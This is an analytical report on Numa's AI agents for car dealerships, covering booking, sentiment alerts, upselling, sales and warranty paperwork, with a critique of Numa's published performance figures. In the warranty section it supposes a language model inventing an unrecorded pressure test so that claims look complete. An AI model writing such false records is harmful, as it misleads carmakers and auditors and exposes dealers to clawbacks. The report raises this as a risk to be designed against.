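Numa launched the current version of Smart Inbox in November 2025. Used Car News' *Numa Introduces Voice AI for Dealer Inbox* reports that it gives each customer a single thread with their calls, texts, repair details, appointments and staff notes. Service advisors, the parts department and the business development center share the thread on a computer or in a mobile app. The software answers routine messages and drafts replies to others for an employee to check and send, according to Numa's *What an AI Inbox Agent Does for Car Dealerships*. It also sorts messages by urgency, subject and the person responsible.

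A shared thread keeps the conversation available when the advisor who knows the customer is off sick or has left the company. If the texts were on the advisor's personal phone, the store would lose them. Employees still have to handle any requests the agent could not finish overnight. These wait for the morning shift, as voicemails did, but the employee can read what the caller wanted before calling back.

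### A brake inspection booked at 7 a.m.

Suppose the driver with the grinding brakes calls at 7:00 on a Tuesday morning, half an hour before the service desk opens. The store uses CDK Drive as its DMS and Xtime as its scheduler. The details are invented, but the order of the steps follows Hamilton's account of a Numa booking.

| Time | What the agent does | Lookup or write |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00:00 | Answers the forwarded call and searches for the caller's number | Lookup in CDK: one customer, with a 2021 Equinox |
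| 7:00:15 | Confirms the car and asks what is wrong. The driver describes the noise and asks for Thursday after ten | None |
| 7:00:40 | Searches for a brake inspection slot on Thursday | Lookup in Xtime: 10:30 and 11:15 are open |
| 7:00:50 | Offers 10:30, and the driver accepts | None |
| 7:01:00 | Tries to book 10:30 | Write to Xtime: rejected, because another customer has just taken the slot online |
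| 7:01:05 | Checks Thursday again | Lookup in Xtime: 11:15 is still open |
| 7:01:10 | Apologises and offers 11:15, and the driver accepts | None |
| 7:01:20 | Books 11:15 | Write to Xtime: accepted |
| 7:01:25 | Tells the driver that the appointment is booked and sends a text with the details | Write to the messaging system |
| 7:01:35 | Ends the call and files the recording, transcript and summary | Write to Smart Inbox |

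Xtime rejected the booking at 7:01:00 because the calendar had changed after the agent checked it, while the driver was deciding. If the agent had said "You're all set for 10:30" before Xtime replied, the driver would have arrived on Thursday without an appointment. Developers can prevent this by letting the agent confirm a time only after the scheduler accepts it. If the scheduler supports it, the code can also reserve a slot for a minute while the caller decides.

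Numa says its connection to live data prevents double-booking but does not explain what the agent does when a scheduler rejects a booking or fails to respond. A dealer can test this before signing by asking for a demonstration in which someone else books the slot during the call. If Xtime had been offline, the agent could only have taken the driver's details and left the request in Smart Inbox for an advisor to enter after 7:30.

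## What do the agents do beyond answering service calls?

Numa's other products use the same calls, texts and repair records that the Appointment Agent uses to book a visit. They look for unhappy customers, repairs drivers have put off and people who might buy a car. In 2026, Numa also moved towards handling warranty paperwork and running the workshop.

### Spotting an unhappy customer before the survey

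Numa launched LiveCSI, its tool for finding heat cases, in January 2026. Ginn's *Real-Time Customer Sentiment Monitoring for Car Dealerships* defines a heat case as a frustrated customer who has not yet filed a complaint or a bad survey and whom the store can still win back. Muller's *Numa CEO Tasso Roumeliotis on the Millionaire Car Salesman Podcast* relays the chief executive's account of how the software finds these customers. The software collects calls, voicemails and texts, including calls where the customer hung up, and evaluates them every 15 minutes. It classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and judges whether the employee showed empathy and solved the problem. Heat cases appear in a red group on a dashboard, where a manager can read the exchange and phone the customer.

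Roumeliotis says only 2% to 10% of customers answer a carmaker's survey, and that the dealer sees the results 45 days later. Numa's LiveCSI covers everyone who calls or texts, and its 15-minute delay matters little when the car is in the shop all day. But carmakers still base bonuses on their own surveys, so a dealership can improve its LiveCSI score without earning anything extra.

Detecting emotion in speech is harder than transcribing it. The pitch, loudness and speed of a voice show how agitated a speaker is, but are less reliable for telling whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed. Researchers have trained and tested much emotion-detection software on actors, whose anger is more obvious than most customers', and accuracy tends to fall on natural speech. Human listeners also often disagree about the emotion in a recording. The words help, but they can mislead when a customer is sarcastic,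 as in "Great, another day without my truck." According to Digital Dealer's *Numa Unveils LiveCSI* (2026), Numa's software picks up "tone escalation", but Numa does not explain whether the software analyses the sound of the call or only the transcript.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when most customers are content. Muller puts heat cases at 33 in every 1,000 customers. Suppose this is the true number of unhappy customers, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Both percentages are illustrative because Numa's product pages give no error rates.

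| Out of 1,000 customers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 33 unhappy | 30 | 3 |
| 967 others | 48 | 919 |

The software would be right about 95% of customers, but more than 60% of its alerts would be false. A store with 310 repair orders a week would get about 24 alerts, and 15 of them would be false. If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of satisfied customers, three-quarters of the alerts would be correct.

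A false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary phone call, while a miss can lose the store a customer, so it makes sense to accept quite a few false alarms. But if there are too many, managers may stop reading the alerts. Roumeliotis says negative sentiment is ten times as common at 5 p.m. as at 8 a.m., so most alerts arrive when managers have the least time to check them.

Misses are harder to notice. An angry customer who says nothing, or complains only to the cashier, leaves no call or text to analyse. Managers may also stop checking conversations themselves, so one with the wrong label may go unread. Sherry Thomas, a director at New Century Autos, told Digital Dealer that Numa's labels and summaries had spared managers from reading whole conversations to understand a complaint.

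Unanswered calls are among the most useful signals software can catch, and counting them is much more reliable than judging tone of voice. Ginn describes a customer who called three times about a repair. The store logged every call, but nobody told the manager, and the customer left a two-star review.

After LiveCSI flags a customer, it drafts a plan for winning them back. Roumeliotis told the podcast that Numa was working on a "do it for me" button that would have an AI agent carry out the plan by offering a discount, writing to the customer or giving the manager a script for a call. Numa has since advertised more automation. In April it reported that some heat cases were "automatically resolved", and its home page now lists a Heat Case Agent. But Hodges says in Numa's own buyer's guide that very upset customers need a person to calm them first. An agent can reasonably find out why a car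 is late and tell the customer, but a manager should decide on refunds and speak to anyone who is angry.

Errors can also affect employees. Muller says dozens of stores show their advisors' LiveCSI rankings on a television in the service department. An advisor whose customers are waiting for a back-ordered part could fall in the rankings without having done anything wrong.

### Finding work in old records

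Opportunities follows up when a customer declines a recommended repair. The advisor records the refusal in the DMS, and Shang's *Automated Outbound Campaigns for Car Dealerships* says this entry triggers a message within 48 hours that names the repair and offers a way to book it. An employee takes over if the customer wants to discuss the price or timing. Numa's SourceForge listing adds that the software can also phone customers, which is subject to stricter legal rules.

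Shang estimates that a store with 200 declined jobs a month could recover 40 of them, worth $18,000 at $450 each. That assumes 20% of the customers book. But in the same article, Shang gives 15% to 25% as the share who *respond*, and some of those will only ask a question or say no again. If half of those who respond book, the store gains $9,000 in sales, or about $4,400 in gross profit at AutoNation's 49% margin.

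The record also doesn't show why the customer said no. Some drivers couldn't afford the repair, and others have since had it done at a cheaper garage, which the dealership's DMS would not show. It is therefore safer to ask whether the brakes still need attention than to say they do. Automatic reminders also go out whether or not the original recommendation was sound. Michael Crossen, who manages auto testing at Consumer Reports, advises owners to pay only for the maintenance in the owner's manual unless the dealership can explain why the car needs more. Consumer Reports' *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service* reports that AI agents remove the limits on how many sales pitches a dealership can make in a day. Its examples come from Numa's rivals, but the same concern applies to Opportunities.

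Recall reminders are easier to justify, because the repair is free for the owner and a defect can be dangerous. Only a relatively small share of owners bring their cars in, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Vehicle Recalls*. The software has to check the latest recall records before it sends a reminder, because another dealership may already have done the work. Dealers also see these visits as a chance to sell. AutoAlert, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports article, advertises "turning a safety event into a sales event".

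Opportunities also looks for customers who might trade in their cars. Numa's *Equity Mining Software for Car Dealerships* gives two triggers for contacting an owner, positive equity or a lease with 90 days left to run. Equity is the value of the car minus what the owner still owes on it, so an owner with a $24,000 car and a $17,000 loan has $7,000 to put towards the next one. The software combines the car's estimated value with the loan balance, lease date and service history, then contacts the owner, and an employee takes over when the owner replies. The equity estimate can be wrong because the car's value depends on its condition and the store may not know that the owner has refinanced the loan.

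Dealers also want service customers' cars as stock. Kelley Blue Book's *From Buzz to Business at NADA 2026* recommends asking these customers if they want a valuation, because a dealer can buy their cars more cheaply than in other markets. Numa's Service Advisor Agent prompts the advisor when a customer with an open repair order looks likely to trade in. That can help a driver who faces a $4,000 bill on a $5,000 car. But the dealership profits whether the driver repairs the car or replaces it, so its advice on which to choose isn't neutral.

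Numa has also connected its follow-up tools to UVeye, a company whose cameras scan cars for damage and wear as they drive in. In the press release, the companies promised that "100% of inspection detection turns into approved work", which cannot be literally true because customers can decline the work.

### Selling cars after closing time

Numa's move into sales is recent. In WardsAuto's *AI Powered Platform Aims to Boost Dealerships Service Department Profits*, Roumeliotis said the company would stay in the service department for now because it was "the profit center". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that by October 2024 the software could remind prospective buyers who had stopped replying and copy sales enquiries into the DMS. Roumeliotis told CDG that Numa still had "less reach into sales" before it bought Ficus in April 2026.

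Ficus gave Numa its first dedicated sales tools. Ficus founder Lucas Florence said in Numa's announcement that his company had concentrated on "visibility, accountability, and execution inside dealership sales teams". That sounds more like software for managing salespeople than an agent that talks to buyers. Numa has not explained how much of its new sales agent came from Ficus and how much it built on its own Voice AI.

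The Numa for Sales agent takes calls about cars. Numa's *The store closes. The selling doesn’t* gives an invented example in which a buyer phones a Chevrolet dealership at 8:42 p.m. about a grey Traverse that the store sold the day before. The buyer wants a third row of seats, has about $40,000 to spend and owns a 2017 Equinox. The agent searches 142 vehicles and finds a newer Traverse at $38,900 and a used Honda Pilot at $33,400. It rules out a $58,200 Tahoe as too expensive and books a test drive for 10 the next morning. The salesperson receives the buyer's requirements, the two suggestions and the details of the Equinox trade-in.

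Most of this is a database search, which a language model can do well if the inventory is up to date. The risk is that the agent promises something the store doesn't deliver. In another sample call on the same page, it offers to hold two cars until the next day. If a salesperson sells one to a walk-in customer before the caller arrives, the caller has a fair complaint. The store therefore has to either let the agent reserve cars or stop it from offering to hold them.

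Numa is also inconsistent about trade-ins. It says on its sales page that the agent "values the trade", but on its page for Ford dealers it says only that the agent "captures" it. Quoting a figure is riskier than recording the car's model, mileage and condition, because the caller may describe a scratched car as perfect and then expect the full amount at the dealership. A dealer should ask whether the agent gives callers a number, where that number comes from and whether the agent makes clear that an inspection could change it.

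Hodges's buyer's guide lists "trade-in and vehicle purchase conversations" among the calls that voice AI shouldn't handle, but Numa now sells an agent for those conversations. A store could reconcile the two by having the agent answer factual questions and book the visit, while a salesperson negotiates the price, the trade-in and the loan. Numa lets each store set rules for when a call goes to a person, so this division is possible. But Numa advertises that the agent can do more, including fully discuss the buyer's needs and budget. Numa says it tested the agent on a luxury dealership's entire inventory and ran rival products through the same calls, but it doesn't give the number of calls or the scores.

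### Writing warranty claims

Warranty paperwork differs from the agents' other work because it is written for the carmaker. Grigera Naón reports that Numa's platform handles routine warranty paperwork, and Roumeliotis told her that AI can do it "instantly". But Numa's home page lists no warranty product, and the company has not explained which parts of a claim the software writes or who checks them.

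Requirements vary by brand, but a claim generally has to give the car's VIN, its mileage and the date of the repair. It also repeats the complaint, cause and correction (the "three Cs") from the repair order. It names the failed part and lists any fault codes stored in the car, along with a labour code that determines how many hours the carmaker will pay for. The technician's time records have to support the claim, and some expensive repairs need the carmaker's approval in advance.

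Carmakers reject claims when the warranty has expired, when the damage comes from wear or misuse, or when the labour code doesn't match the repair. After paying, a carmaker can still audit the dealership by comparing claims with their repair orders. If a signature, test result or time record is missing, the carmaker can take the money back, even if the technician did the work properly. NADA's total of $32.1 billion for warranty work comes to about $1.9 million per US dealership a year, so losing 5% of that in an audit would cost a store almost $95,000.

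AI could prevent some of these losses by checking the repair order before the car leaves. If the carmaker wants a pressure test for a leaking water pump and the technician has not recorded one, the software can prompt the technician for it while the pump is still on the bench. It can also turn hurried notes into clear sentences and catch a labour code that belongs to a different repair.

The same fluency can make claims worse. If the technician writes only "pump leaking, replaced", a language model trained on thousands of claims might add that a pressure test confirmed the leak, because successful claims usually mention one. The claim would look complete and probably get paid, but it would be false, and an auditor who asked for the test result would find nothing. One badly designed prompt could repeat the mistake across hundreds of claims. Collecting the evidence also takes longer than writing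 the claim. A safe system would leave missing facts blank, ask the technician about them, and have the employee responsible for warranty claims approve the final version.

### Getting into the workshop

All these functions suffer when the DMS is out of date. Numa bought SocketTime in August, which addresses that problem more directly than Numa's other products do. According to Pulse 2.0's *Numa Acquires SocketTime To Bring AI Into Dealership Service Operations*, SocketTime's software already handles scheduling, the advisor's write-up of the customer's complaint, and assigning jobs to technicians. It also covers electronic inspection checklists, customer messages, trade-in appraisals and preparing used cars for sale.

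Suppose the technician inspecting the car with grinding brakes on Thursday at 11:15 finds that it needs new discs as well as pads, which adds two hours. In many stores, the advisor gets the customer's approval but the calendar still shows a short job, so the agent keeps offering that technician's afternoon to other callers. SocketTime updates the shop's available capacity to account for the approved work. The store can then stop overbooking and give the driver a later pickup time before the original one has passed.

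Workshop software also collects information as technicians work. When a technician opens a checklist or accepts the next job, the software records the time and status without anyone having to write an update for the customer. Technicians can still forget to log a step, but they have more reason to do it when doing so brings up their next job.

Numa wants AI to do more than SocketTime does now, including reordering jobs according to capacity, difficulty and each technician's skills, turning inspection videos into messages that customers can approve, and sending delay notices automatically. Most of these uses still need a person. For example, only the customer can approve a repair, and a foreman may know that a technician is working more slowly because of a sore back.

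A store gets the full benefit only if it runs SocketTime's tools, and many of Numa's customers already use Xtime or another scheduler. In April, Roumeliotis told CDG that Numa was not forcing dealers to "rip-and-replace" their existing systems. In August, he said of service department software, "You have to own the workflow itself." Dealers who like their current scheduler may see a conflict between those two statements.

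### One truck, eight steps

Numa's marketing piece *Built for how Ford dealers operate* follows an imaginary owner of a 2019 F-150 pickup through one day. It shows how Numa wants the functions to connect. The last column below adds the work that people do.

| Time | What happens | Function | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:06 a.m. | Numa answers before the store opens and sees that the truck has an open recall | Voice AI | Nothing |
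| 7:09 a.m. | It books an appointment | Appointment Agent | Nothing |
| 9:30 a.m. | A text confirms the drop-off | Reminders | Nothing |
| 10:15 a.m. | The recall and a coolant service that the owner turned down in March appear on the repair order | Opportunities | The advisor raises the coolant service, and the owner decides |
| 12:40 p.m. | The owner texts for news and gets the status from the DMS | Smart Inbox | Somebody keeps the repair order up to date |
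| 2:50 p.m. | The owner sounds annoyed about the wait, and the general manager gets an alert | LiveCSI | A manager calls the owner and speeds up the repair |
| 4:05 p.m. | A reminder moves up the chain until the service director takes responsibility | LiveCSI | The director deals with the problem |
| 5:20 p.m. | The owner mentions trading in the truck, and Numa books a test drive for Saturday | Numa for Sales | A salesperson appraises the truck and negotiates |

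Because service and sales use the same record, the owner's remark at 5:20 reaches a salesperson without anyone having to copy it into the CRM. The earlier part of the afternoon is less impressive, because at 4:05, 75 minutes after the alert, the software still hasn't found anyone to take charge. By 5:20 the owner is interested in buying a new truck, but Numa never shows how the store resolved the problem. Resolving it depended on an employee who could get the repair moving.

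### How close is an "AI COO"?

"In two years, every general manager will have an AI COO," Roumeliotis said in the announcement Popa reported. A chief operating officer (COO) runs a company's daily business, which in a dealership would mean deciding which jobs come first, moving staff between tasks, approving spending and settling disputes between departments.

Today's agents book work, follow up with customers, raise alerts and remind managers, but they don't run the store as a COO would. If a technician goes home sick at 1 p.m. on a fully booked day, a COO would decide which cars to finish, who could take over the others, which customers should get the remaining loan cars and whether to pay overtime. Numa's agents can take calls from the customers whose cars are late, and LiveCSI can flag the angry ones. Numa plans to have SocketTime reorder the technicians' jobs, but it doesn't do this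 yet.

Impel, which also sells AI to dealerships, argues that no single supplier will ever own all of a store's software. It expects one AI system to coordinate products from many companies, with human partners and access to every system. Impel has a commercial interest in that view, as Numa does in the opposite one, but both visions require current data from every department and permission to act on it. SocketTime could provide more of the data. The dealer decides whether to grant permission, and Numa promises to keep people involved where "judgment, empathy, and trust matter most". Software that suggests a new plan for the afternoon is realistic by late 2028, though most general managers will probably still want to approve the overtime themselves.

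## How strong is the evidence that the agents work?

Numa's agents certainly answer calls and book repairs, since dealers can see the appointments on their own calendars. It is much less clear how much money the agents make for a dealership. Almost every published figure comes from Numa, which has not published a comparison with similar dealerships that did not use its software. The company has also used the same number to mean different things at different times.

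### Numa's claims side by side

The October 2024 entry below comes from Pulse 2.0's *Numa*, a report on the Series B. Numa's pages for Ford and GM dealers are undated.

| Subject | Claim | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply time | 23 hours to 13 minutes | Pulse 2.0, October 2024; Numa's home page, November 2026 | Average wait for a reply |
| Reply time | 24 hours to 20 minutes | Numa, April 2026 | Wait for a reply |
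| Reply time | 23 hours to under 10 minutes | Numa, July 2026 | Average wait for a reply |
| Reply time | 23 hours to 24 minutes | Popa, November 2026 | Wait for a reply at GM stores |
| Volume | 20 million | Numa, January 2025 | Calls answered |
| Volume | 150 million | Numa's Ford page | Calls handled |
| Volume | 1 billion | Numa, August 2026 | Calls handled |
| Volume | 1 billion | Numa's home page, November 2026 | Calls, texts and chats |
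| Booking rate | 85% | Numa, April 2026 | Not stated |
| Booking rate | More than 80% | Numa's home page, November 2026 | Not stated |
| Booking rate | 62.6% | Numa's GM page | Qualified sales conversations |
| Satisfaction | CSI up 25% | Numa's Ford page | Average rise, scale not stated |
| Money lost | $1.17 million a year | Numa, August 2026 | Missed service calls at the average dealership |
| Money lost | $850,000 a year | Numa's GM page | Unanswered calls at the average dealership |
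| Money gained | $1.2 million a year | Numa's Ford page | "Added profit" per dealership |
| Money gained | $3 billion in all | Numa's Ford page | Repair revenue "rescued" at all dealerships |

### How much faster do dealerships reply?

The 13-minute figure has not changed since October 2024, although Numa has grown from about 600 dealerships to more than 1,500. An average would almost certainly have changed as that many stores joined, so Numa is probably repeating an old measurement.

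Numa has changed how it describes its 23-hour starting point. In 2024 it said it had reduced reply times from 23 hours, which suggests that it had measured its customers before they began using the software. In August 2026 it said the average dealership takes 23 hours to reply, and its home page now calls the figure an industry average. The difference matters because dealers who buy Numa may not have had average reply times before. If a store used to reply in two hours, the software has saved its customers less than two hours.

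Numa's *One system runs the INFINITI store* repeats, for Infiniti dealers, the same drop from 23 hours to 24 minutes that Popa reported for GM stores. The page still has a placeholder where the number of Nissan and Infiniti dealerships should be.

Averages can also mislead. If a store replies to half its customers after one hour and the rest after 45 hours, its average is 23 hours, a wait no customer had. Numa says on its GM page that 32% of customer conversations never get an answer, but it doesn't explain how it counts those in an average or whether an automatic text counts as a reply.

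Numa's *Courtesy Auto turns missed calls into booked appointments across seven stores* reports that the median wait for a *human* reply to a message at Courtesy Chevrolet was about seven minutes over 13 weeks in mid-2026. Numa gives no earlier figure for the store for comparison.

Numa's most believable claim is still that customers get faster replies. Software that answers at 9 p.m. saves the caller from waiting until morning, whatever the exact average reply time is.

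### What do the totals and booking rates count?

The total of 1 billion calls cannot be right. Numa had answered 20 million calls by January 2025. Even if it had served 1,300 dealerships from then on, it would have had to answer about 1,300 calls a day at each one to reach 1 billion by August 2026. In 2024, its AI handled 16,500 calls per dealership, or 45 a day, according to Numa's own data. The billion almost certainly includes texts and chats, as Numa's home page now says. The 150 million on the Ford page may be the number of calls alone.

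Booking rates depend on which conversations are counted, and Numa doesn't say which it counted for its 85% and 80% figures. At Courtesy Chevrolet, Numa reports that the Appointment Agent booked 663 of 1,879 booking conversations, or 35.3%. Two articles on Numa's site report higher rates from Chrysler dealerships. Numa's *Does an AI Voice Agent Actually Improve Appointment Booking Rates?* gives 80% of AI-handled calls at one, and Shang's *What Happens When You Stop Making Response Optional* gives 56%. The 80% on Numa's home page could come from a single good store.

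According to the same Numa article on booking rates, a well-run BDC books 30% to 40% of its inbound calls. By that measure, the agent at Courtesy Chevrolet does about as well as a good human team. That would be useful, because the agent also works at night, but the rate is well below 80%.

The 62.6% rate for sales calls covers only "qualified" conversations. For example, if the software classes 60 of 100 callers as serious buyers and 38 of those 60 book a visit, the rate is about 63% for qualified conversations but 38% for all calls. A stricter definition of "qualified" would raise the rate even if the dealership sold no more cars.

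A dealership also earns nothing from a booking if the customer doesn't show up. Numa says the no-show rate is around 20% at most dealerships. At that rate, Courtesy's 663 bookings would lead to about 530 visits. *Customer Appointment Analysis in Automobile Dealerships*, by Saha, Hubele and McDonald, found that some stores have many missed appointments and others have few, so a store's own rate would give a better estimate.

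Numa's customer satisfaction (CSI) figures are also hard to interpret without the scale and starting score. Numa reports that the average score at Zumbrota Ford rose from 4.7 to 4.88, an increase of about 4%. The scale appears to run to five, in which case a store that starts at 4.7 cannot improve by 25%. The 20-point rise that Numa claimed in April would be large on a 100-point scale but small on a 1,000-point one.

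Numa also says that 86% of the unhappy customers it flags return for service within six months. Some would have come back anyway, for instance because their cars were still under warranty. To know whether the alerts help, a dealer would need the return rate for similar customers whom no manager called.

### Where the $1.17 million comes from

Numa published its estimate of lost revenue in December 2024. According to Digital Dealer's *Numa Releases 2024 Industry Trends in Auto Service & Repair* (2024), it drew on about 600 service departments. They missed an average of 158 appointment calls a month, and a store at the 75th percentile missed 216. Numa valued each call at $450, its figure for the average repair order:

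- 158 calls × 12 months × $450 = $853,200
- 216 calls × 12 months × $450 = $1,166,400

The $1.17 million in lost revenue is for a store that misses more calls than three-quarters of the others. The average from the same data is $850,000, the figure on the GM page. CBT News' *Numa’s 2024 insights reveal $1.17M in lost revenue from missed service calls* gave both figures and said which was the average. By August 2026, Numa was attributing the $1.17 million to "the average dealership", which overstates its own average by 37%.

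Even the lower figure assumes that every missed call loses the store a repair. Car Dealership Guy's *Missed appointments are costing dealerships major service revenue* describes the 158 as missed *appointments*, but one customer may call several times. Moran's *How AI Voice Solved These Dealership BDC Bottlenecks* reports that Numa "rescued" 6,300 calls from 3,400 customers in 30 days at a Honda dealership, or almost two calls per customer.

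Numa's other published figures allow a more cautious estimate.

| Step | Assumption | Left each month |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment calls | Numa's average | 158 |
| Separate customers | 1.85 calls each, as at the Honda store | 85 |
| Customers who never call back | 75%, according to Moran | 64 |
| Customers who would have booked | 35%, as at Courtesy Chevrolet | 23 |
| Customers who would have turned up | 80%, based on Numa's no-show rate | 18 |

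Eighteen visits a month at $450 each come to about $97,000 a year. The 35% may be too low, because these callers already wanted an appointment. If all 64 had booked and 80% had turned up, the loss would be about $276,000. Both amounts are far below $853,000, but they could still justify buying the software. At AutoNation's 49% margin, $97,000 in sales leaves about $48,000 in gross profit. That would cover the $33,600 annual cost of the software, even at the higher of the two bills estimated earlier, $2,800 a month.

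All 600 dealerships in Numa's data were already its customers. If the 158 calls are ones that employees missed and Numa then answered, the dealerships didn't lose all the business from those calls.

Moran says a typical dealership misses 300 to 500 calls a week, about ten times Numa's figure for appointment calls. He estimates that a store missing 400 calls a week puts $6.5 million a year at risk, but an average US dealership sells only about $10 million in service and parts a year. For the Honda store, he assumes that 35% of the 6,300 calls became repair orders, which gives about 2,200 orders worth $990,000 in one month. Applying the same rate to the 3,400 customers instead gives 1,190 orders worth $536,000, which would still be nearly as much work as an average store does in a month.

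"Rescued" calls include more than bookings. At Courtesy, Numa counts a call as rescued if it leads to a scheduled callback, a text conversation or a transfer to an employee. A call from a driver who only wants to know whether the car is ready can therefore count as rescued.

### Did dealerships gain $1.2 million in profit?

On its Ford page, Numa labels the same $1.2 million both "added profit" and "revenue recaptured", but profit is much smaller than revenue. At AutoNation's margin, a $450 repair leaves about $220 in gross profit, out of which the store has to pay its other expenses, including Numa's bill.

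If the $1.2 million is revenue, the gross profit is about $590,000. McKinsey's *Optimizing dealer profitability with a service center tune-up* puts typical service margins at 45% to 55%, or $540,000 to $660,000 on that revenue. To gain $1.2 million in gross profit, a store would need about $2.4 million in extra sales, nearly a quarter of an average dealership's service and parts business.

The $3 billion total also suggests that the "added profit" is really revenue. If 1,500 dealerships each gained $1.2 million in revenue a year, together they would add $1.8 billion a year and reach $3 billion in 20 months. Numa reported $1 billion in January 2025, so the total has grown by $2 billion in about 22 months. It averaged roughly 1,100 dealerships over that time, so the increase works out to about $1 million per dealership per year, reasonably close to the $1.2 million figure.

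Numa's $3 billion revenue figure does not fit its number of appointments. In January 2025, Numa reported 2.2 million rescued appointments and $1 billion in revenue, or about $455 per appointment. It now reports 4 million booked appointments and $3 billion. The extra 1.8 million appointments would have to bring in about $1,100 each, more than twice NADA's average for a customer-paid repair order. Numa has not explained either total. It may now count repairs that employees booked after a transferred call, or it may have changed the value it assigns to an appointment.

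None of these figures shows how much revenue is new. Shang reports an average revenue increase of 12% after dealerships install Numa, based on its quarterly reviews with customers. For an average store, 12% of service and parts sales is about $1.2 million, which could be the source of the Ford figure. But service revenue has been rising across dealerships. At the listed groups, gross profit from parts and service grew by an average of almost 9% a year from 2020 to 2025, although 2020 was a low starting point. A store that grew by 12% might have grown by 9% without any new software.

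Shang also cites a dealer group with several stores that attributed $1.5 million in extra service and parts revenue to Numa in 2025. That averages at most $750,000 per store, even if the group had only two.

### What dealers report

Willis Auto Campus in Iowa is Numa's most detailed success story. The group sells nine brands, each with its own carmaker survey. In Simonds's *From Underwater to Above Average*, chief operating officer Matt Sokolowski says the group went from beating the national average on two brands to beating it on seven. In Numa's *Willis Automotive transforms communication and delivers its best CSI year*, Ryan Carlstedt, who runs the group's service and parts business, recalls that four or five brands were above average in 2024 and seven or eight in 2025. By these accounts, the number of brands above average rose by two to five.

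The comparison with national averages makes this better evidence than a rise in the score alone, because it accounts for changes that affected every dealer. Carlstedt also says customers stopped complaining about communication in their survey comments, as one would expect if Numa were helping. Sokolowski says the average time to reply to a voicemail fell from a day to ten minutes.

But Willis was also making other changes. Carlstedt ran a staff culture campaign called "Make Work Fun Again", and Sokolowski said the group had earlier relied on tools when it should have been training its people. A group with unusually poor scores is also likely to improve somewhat the next year by chance. Labour sales to customers who pay for their own repairs rose 8% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Carlstedt said of the increase, "I don't know where it comes from", but mentioned video inspections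 and Numa's sales advice as possible causes.

Bill Camastro, general manager of Gold Coast Cadillac in New Jersey, reports a larger financial gain. On Numa's home page, he credits the agents with a 40% increase in profits. In an earlier, undated Numa announcement about GM's support programme, he said gross profits were "up 40% year over year", but not which year he meant or whether the figure covered the whole dealership. According to Car Dealership Guy's *Why Gold Coast Cadillac bets on the customer relationship* (2026), Camastro has used Numa for five years. That period includes the car shortage, when profits rose sharply at dealerships across the country.

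Gold Coast also books each buyer's first service visit before the car leaves the lot, gives buyers Camastro's mobile number and is expanding its fleet of loan cars from 75 to 90. These practices could bring in more repair work and may help explain why 40% of Gold Coast's customers book service online, compared with an industry average of about 10%.

Other results are more modest. Numa's *Team Gillman uses AI agents to increase revenue, reduce headcount* reports that the software helped a seven-store group reach 662 of 1,203 customers who needed a return call, while the other 45% didn't hear from anyone. At Courtesy, complaints about the AI nearly disappeared only after Numa let callers ask for a person at any point.

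Numa also chooses which dealers to feature, and the dealerships that cancelled don't appear on its site. If one in 50 of its 1,500 dealerships had a 40% rise in profits for reasons unrelated to the agents, Numa would have 30 such stories to choose from.

Even accurate counts of bookings can overstate the gain from Numa. Shang and Moran describe a Ford dealership where Numa found 23 potential appointments on its first day. Within a week, the store went from offering next-day appointments to being booked five days ahead. Some of those 23 customers might have called again or booked online anyway. Once the workshop is full, another booking mostly makes somebody wait longer, and the store earns more only if it can do more repairs. Some drivers may also go to a competitor such as Jiffy Lube rather than wait five days.

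### What independent research adds

The best experiment on voice agents comes from recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then judged the interviews and decided whom to hire. The applicants were responding to 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 67,056 of 70,884 applications entered the experiment. Some of those applicants could choose between AI and a person, so the main results compare only the 53,660 whom the researchers assigned to one or the other.

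According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Applicants were assigned to interviewers at random, so differences between the applicants cannot easily explain the result.

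The experiment shows that a voice agent can gather useful information from thousands of ordinary people, which is also the first part of booking a repair. It doesn't show that an agent can write to a busy calendar or report on a repair. Applicants also have a strong reason to stay on the line, while a driver can hang up and try another garage. On the other hand, the AI interviewer had to compete with a trained recruiter, while Numa's agent only has to do better than voicemail when a customer calls at 9 p.m.

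eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review them. At a dealership where AI handles 16,500 calls a year, a 7% fault rate would affect more than 1,100 calls. Newer voice models may do better, but a phone line and a connection to the DMS add other sources of faults.

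Laboratory tests of customer service agents check more of the job. The best-known family began with τ-bench, in which a text agent handles simulated shop and airline customers. The software grades the agent on the final state of the database, so an agent that promises a refund but never enters it fails. A dealership's agent should likewise fail if it confirms an appointment that isn't on the calendar. τ²-bench added support for phone and internet service, and *τ-Voice* moved these tasks to spoken conversations.

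These tests also measure consistency. *DuplexWorld* explains a measure called Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A dealer can therefore learn very little from one perfect demonstration about how the agent will handle the next hundred calls.

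In τ²-bench, agents' success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a customer through a task instead of doing it alone. Agents could have the same difficulty when asking a driver to find a warning light or read out a mileage. But these tests all use simulated callers, and none includes a car dealership. Their scores can help a dealership rule out a weak model but not predict how many repairs it will sell.

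Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and record what happens, could test real dealerships. The Pied Piper study of transferred calls described earlier suggests that they can catch problems an appointment count would miss. Pied Piper's larger annual study covers replies to online enquiries. In its *2024 Auto Dealer Group ILE Official Scores Ranked* (2024), the industry average was 62 and the listed dealer groups scored between 56 and 87. Ganley gained 13 points in a year and Victory lost 10. When scores change that much, it is risky to credit a new product with one group's improvement, although the study did not measure how well the groups answer service calls.

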